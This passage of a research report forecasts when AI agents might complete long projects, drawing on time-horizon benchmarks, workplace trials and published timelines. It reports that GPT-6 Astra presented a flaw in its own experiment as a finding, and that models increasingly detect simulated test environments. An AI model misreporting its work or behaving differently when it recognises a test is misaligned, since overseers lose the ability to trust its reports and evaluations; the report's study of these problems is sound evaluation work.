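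Trials that test agents on people's own recurring work include more of the missing context. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to get agents to do three pieces of work from Epoch: rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article from supplied data, and copy a finished article into two publishing systems. The standard was whether Ho would use the result.

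All three attempts failed. The website worked but gave wrong predictions. The article was still full of small errors after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, and Ho would rather have started again. In the copying task, which takes Ho about two hours, the agent invented the footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5 or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029.

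Epoch later expanded this into a regular test in which staff grade the output against the standards they apply to human work. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a task with that score has still failed. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and it reported this as an important finding about the models. A colleague who relied on that report would have based the next stage on a mistake.

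In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard either.

Such a trial is easy to copy, and an employee can run one in an afternoon. The people who do the work also know what a usable result looks like. But Ho deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for AI, so the failures don't show how well agents do the whole job. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. That makes sense for a test meant to find remaining weaknesses, but an evaluator who wants to follow a trend should keep solved tasks in, or the average will understate progress.

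Companies can also track automation without setting any tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for AI research. One compares AI alone, people alone, and people and AI together under rules fixed in advance about who may step in. Automatic time tracking would show whether researchers' hours are moving from coding to checking and coordination. A list of the actions AI systems may take without approval would show how much authority a company has given them, which no test of ability can measure.

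These metrics are most useful together, as Chan and colleagues say. If researchers spend less time on review, for instance, it matters whether more defects get through. METR combined several kinds of evidence in this way when it assessed Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But company-wide figures can't show why a particular project stalled.

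A game can help an evaluator guess which glue work will matter before building the evaluation. METR (2026) designed one in which staff do their ordinary jobs but imagine that AIs have a 200-hour time horizon, with 80% success on 40-hour tasks. A gamemaster decides how well the AIs do on work that is hard to check. The players may find that they spend the whole day waiting for a decision. But the gamemaster's guesses largely determine what goes wrong, so the game can suggest what to measure but can't replace measuring it.

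### What can go wrong

Real staff can't answer the same questions in 171 runs, so language models will have to play most of the colleagues. A simulated colleague tends to reply immediately, politely and in full, which makes asking for help far easier than in an office. To make this more realistic, the evaluator can give each model a list of what the real person knew, delay its replies by as long as that person took, and allow it to answer "I don't know".

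Agents may still notice that their colleagues are simulated. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 55 evaluations in which recent models became better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looked fake. An agent that realises the accountant is a program might ask forty questions it would never ask a busy person. Using real colleagues on ten of the projects would show whether the simulation changes the results.

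Inconsistent judging makes real differences harder to detect. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad projects and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, true success rates of 60% and 40% appear as 58% and 42%, and the evaluator needs about 150 projects per condition instead of 97. Two people should judge each result independently, with a third to settle disagreements. An AI judge is a risky substitute, given how much the Remote Labor Index's AI judge overrated newer models.

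Agents may also have seen the answer. Ho's article was already on Epoch's website, so a later model with internet access could find it. Internal projects are safer, but the finished code may still be in a repository that the agent can search. Evaluators can check for copying by changing a detail, for example by having the manager set the refund limit at 21 days. An agent that writes 30, the figure in the shop's original release, has probably copied the original.

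Unrecorded human help makes agents look more independent than they are, and it is the hardest problem to detect. Someone removing customers' names from the files may also delete an outdated policy, resolving a contradiction that the agent should have found. An engineer may restart a stuck session with a slightly clearer instruction, or run the project three times and submit the best result. Everyone who works on the project or sets up the test should therefore keep a log, and the evaluator should check a sample of the logs against screen recordings.

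## How to turn a time horizon into a forecast for a project

Until several generations of models have been tested on an evaluation that includes coordination, a forecaster has to start from a published time horizon and correct it for what the benchmark leaves out. Expressing each correction in doublings helps, because the corrections can then be added together and multiplied by the doubling time to get a figure in months.

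### The delay formula

Suppose agents' time horizon on real work is k times shorter than their benchmark horizon, and both double every D months. Real work then reaches any given task length later than the benchmark does, by

delay = D × log₂(k)

For OpenAI, Naam reports a benchmark horizon 33 times the workplace horizon at 80% success. That is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. At 50% success, the ratio was about 18, which gives a delay of 15 months.

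Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of k, errors in k change it fairly little. Tripling k adds less than six months. The doubling time matters more, because the whole delay is proportional to it. At the long-run doubling time of about 6.5 months, the same factor of 33 means a delay of 33 months.

If real work also improves more slowly than benchmark scores, the delay keeps growing. Let the horizon on real work double every D₁ months and the benchmark horizon every D₂ months. For a task of length T and a current benchmark horizon of H,

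delay = D₁ × log₂(k) + (D₁ − D₂) × log₂(T / H)

If k is 18, H is 40 hours, and the doubling time is 5 months at work and 3.6 months on the benchmark, agents reach 200-hour tasks at work 24 months after they reach them on the benchmark. For 2,000-hour tasks the delay is 29 months. OpenAI's figures are compatible with a workplace doubling time of either 3.6 or 5 months, so we can't tell from them whether the second term is zero.

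### When agents might complete 200-hour tasks

The naive extrapolation by Kinniment and colleagues reaches 200-hour tasks at 50% success in July 2027. A forecast for assigned work starts instead from the workplace horizon of 2.2 hours, calculated earlier from OpenAI's October 2026 data. That horizon must double log₂(200/2.2), or 6.5, times to reach 200 hours. It would get there in September 2028, after about 23 months, if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2029 if it doubled every five months.

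The table starts from the September 2028 forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | September 2028 | – |
| Start from the benchmark horizon of 40 hours | July 2027 | 14 months earlier |
| The workplace horizon is really one hour | Early 2029 | 4 months later |
| The workplace horizon is really three hours | August 2028 | 2 months earlier |
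| A doubling takes 5 months | Mid-2029 | 9 months later |
| A doubling takes 6.5 months | April 2030 | 19 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | 6 months earlier |
| Agents must succeed 80% of the time | June 2029 | 8 months later |
| The 200 hours are a newcomer's, and an insider needs 40 | January 2028 | 8 months earlier |

The last row uses the low end of METR's ratio between newcomers' and insiders' hours, a difference that is easy to overlook. OpenAI's estimates may give the hours an insider would need, while a contractor's quote gives the hours a newcomer would need. A forecaster should therefore find out whose hours each figure counts before dividing one by the other.

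There are arguments for both a slower and a faster pace. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of companies' spending on compute and they can no longer raise that fraction as quickly. When the post appeared, horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The pace reported in November was the same, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then.

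Growth could also speed up if AI helps to build its successors. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its original data much better than a hyperbolic one, which accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date. But those data ended in March 2025. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before may be reasonable for the next few doublings but not for twenty. It also reaches infinity on a particular date, because infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. Agents would then reach tasks of any length, even a thousand years, by October 2029.

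### From a long task to a finished project

The September 2028 forecast applies to long tasks that somebody has already decided to delegate. That person has usually chosen the goal, decided that an agent might manage the task, and worked out where the result will go. The forecast also extends the trend to tasks 25 times longer than the longest ones in the published success rates, which take eight hours. Even in September 2028, agents would still fail half of their attempts at these tasks.

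To automate a whole project, the agent also has to do the glue work, succeed more reliably, and produce something the client accepts. The next table adds these requirements for a 200-hour project.

| Requirement | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete half of 200-hour tasks | 6.5 | 23 months | 33 months |
| Do more glue work than in a delegated task | 2 | 7 months | 10 months |
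| Have 80% of projects accepted | 3.5 | 12 months | 17 months |
| All three | 12 | May 2030 | October 2031 |

The two doublings for glue work are a placeholder, because nobody has measured the real figure. They match the invented example in the evaluation design, where the extra glue work had the same effect as making a project four times longer. The correction may also be too large, because the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate already involve some missing context and conflicting requirements.

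The estimate of 3.5 doublings assumes that people accept 90% of the work that otherwise succeeds. For 80% of projects to be accepted, the agent then has to succeed on 89% of them, which takes 3.5 doublings on METR's curve at its usual steepness. Correcting separately for reliability and acceptance would give only 2.7 doublings, because it ignores that each extra percentage point of success requires a larger increase in time horizon when the success rate is already high. If people accept only 80% of successful work, no time horizon is long enough, because the agent would have to succeed on every project.

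Twelve doublings of the 40-hour benchmark horizon give about 160,000 hours, or 80 years of full-time work. The required horizon is much longer than the five-week project because, under this method, the extra length allows for differences between the benchmark and the project. Published forecasts contain horizons of a similar size.

A manager who splits the project into stages could get useful results years earlier, as the calculations for linked stages showed. People would still divide the work, handle the handoffs and do some of the checking, so the project would be cheaper but not automated. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't give an agent the authority to settle a dispute between two departments.

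### How published forecasts cross the gap

Most published forecasts are about AI research rather than projects in general. They still depend on an assumption about how well agents must perform on benchmark tasks before they can do the actual work.

The April 2025 timelines supplement to AI 2027, the scenario of very rapid progress, includes a method called benchmarks-and-gaps. The method first forecasts when agents will reach a ceiling score on RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems that METR also uses. It then adds time for each gap between that benchmark and the work of a superhuman coder. One gap is task length, starting with tasks that take a person about a month, at 80% reliability. Others include larger codebases, several projects that have to work together, and work from only a vague description of the goal, without supplied tests.

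An advantage of this method is that critics can dispute each gap separately. The gap for vague goals is close to what this report calls glue work. But the list describes engineering inside an AI company, and it omits delays such as waiting a week for the only security reviewer. The gap sizes were also judgments, because no one had data on how long agents take to cross them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced the method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated, so the allowance for messy work was not the main reason for the largest revision.

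METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) as a simplified version of the newer model. Thomas Kwa of METR chose conservative assumptions for it. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in late 2032, without requiring full coding automation or superhuman judgment about which experiments to run.

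In Kwa's model, the share of research labour that AI can do follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of computing power, with no single horizon at which the work becomes automatic. Messy work therefore delays the last few per cent, and going from 95% to 99% takes more than half as many doublings of computing power as going from 50% to 95%. This seems a more natural picture of a project than a threshold, because agents would take over the checkable parts long before the disputes about aims.

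The curve can still be compared with time horizons. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*, whose claims a language model checks, Kwa's note equates 95% automation with a horizon of 14 years and contrasts this with a median of 125 years. The 125-year figure is presumably the horizon the AI Futures Project requires for fully automated coding.

The 14-year and 125-year requirements look less strange beside the 80 years calculated for the five-week project. No one could time a person on a 125-year task, so such a requirement makes sense only if it means the agent must be skilled enough at tidy tasks to handle untidy ones as well. The ninefold disagreement changes the forecast by only a year. A benchmark horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches 14 years in September 2029 and 125 years in September 2030.

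The AI Futures Project revised its forecast again on 10 November 2026, this time to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

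METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds most. They read it as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from using only the model's runs that match METR's estimate, and the latest from extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report.

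The simpler methods that Lifland and colleagues list don't require an estimate of how long a horizon is sufficient. They extrapolate AI systems' judgment about research, the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation, or the gain in labour, which avoids guessing how benchmark hours translate into real ones. But the evidence comes mainly from one company, and outsiders can't check much of it. Lifland and colleagues also warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

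They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If that happens, the May 2030 date for the 200-hour project will be far too late, because it assumes a constant doubling time. Both of their revisions depended largely on how fast AI speeds up its own development, which a project forecaster can't determine by measuring glue work more carefully.

OpenAI's plans are a useful comparison because the company also publishes success rates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, the workplace horizon would then be about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work. To meet its goal, OpenAI would need either faster progress or a definition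 of "researcher" that leaves people to set the priorities. The company does describe a system that works under human supervision.

### When organisations set the pace

These dates are for what agents can do, and companies may take longer to let them do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society and still be "normal".

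One of their examples is drug development, where AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Unlike many people who use this argument, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

The online shop could treat its own bottlenecks in the same way. Suppose it needs 30 months to change its contracts, satisfy its auditors and decide which payments decisions an agent may take, and that capable agents arrive in 43 months. If the shop starts now, it will be ready before the agents are, and the forecast remains May 2030. If it waits for capable agents before starting, the forecast becomes November 2032, 73 months from now. If it starts now but agents improve faster and arrive in 20 months, the forecast is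 April 2029, when the shop finishes preparing.

This argument is strongest for forecasts about a whole industry, where the slowest regulators and customers matter, and weaker for a single willing company. The rapid growth of Claude-led work at Anthropic shows that at least one organisation can change quickly. But AI companies employ people whose job is to build agents, so an insurer's claims department will probably take longer.

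Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX evaluations test agents on long, messy tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by frontier agents.

If the gap really is growing, D₁ is larger than D₂ in the delay formula, and distant forecasts need the second term. A rejection at one point in time shows that the gap is large, but not whether it is growing. METR's similar trends on messy and tidy tasks don't settle the question either, because a program scored those tasks. Answering it would require repeating Kapoor and colleagues' tests with newer models, which they plan to do.

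### A forecasting procedure

The first step is to classify the project by how complete its specification is and how quickly the agent can find out that something is wrong. Both probably matter more than length. If the tasks in OpenAI's data for monitoring training runs and writing serving code were about equally long, the gap between them equals four doublings of the time horizon on METR's usual curve, or more than 14 months of progress.

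| | Fast feedback | Slow feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete specification** | Translating the payments code into another language, with the old tests | Making an animated advertisement from a fixed brief |
| **Incomplete specification** | Adding store credit to a working refund system | Choosing a payment provider when finance and customer support disagree |

A large project may belong in several cells. The forecast should depend on whichever part would stop the project from being finished, even if that part takes few of the hours.

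**2. Use evidence from the most similar work.** For the code translation, the closest evidence is MirrorCode and the ports of Bun and GitHub's runtime, and METR's curve may be too pessimistic for such work. For store credit, OpenAI's delegated tasks are closer, and the delay formula applies.

The advertisement resembles the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Success on those projects barely depends on their length, so a forecaster should extrapolate the acceptance rate rather than a horizon. The best evidence for the choice of provider comes from DeliverBench and Epoch AI's trials on its own work, but neither gives a horizon yet.

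Forecasts for projects outside software need a further correction, because METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Each factor of ten by which a field's time horizon is shorter than software's adds a year to the forecast at the recent pace of growth.

**3. State a range.** Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is a good example. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. To get the median, Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave somewhat under 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up.

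In March, Cotra replaced this range with a guess of more than 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, the best horizon ended up at the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task suite by then, but it suggests that one surprising model isn't enough reason to abandon a range.

For the payments project, suppose we want to forecast when agents will complete half of such projects, from aim to accepted result, at companies that allow it. With two doublings for glue work and a 90% acceptance rate, the date is mid-2029 if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, mid-2030 if it doubles every five months and August 2031 if it doubles every 6.5 months. A reasonable forecast might have a median of early 2030, a 20th percentile of mid-2028 and an 80th percentile of 2033. The 20th and 80th percentiles are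 judgments. The earlier date allows for accelerating progress, and the later one for the chance that work without quick feedback doesn't follow the trend at all.

**4. Name the observation that would change the forecast.** The best observation will be available soon and will differ depending on which assumption is right. Here, it is the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help, which was 35% in October 2026. That share should reach 50% around March 2027 if the workplace horizon doubles every 3.6 months, around May if it doubles every five months, and in July if it doubles every 6.5 months. If the share is still below 50% in August, the forecast's median should move to 2031 or later.

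The shop could also run its own test by giving an agent the original request for the payments project, including the conflicting wishes of finance and customer support, and seeing whether the agent asks which of them matters more. If it asks in most trials, two doublings for glue work are probably too many.
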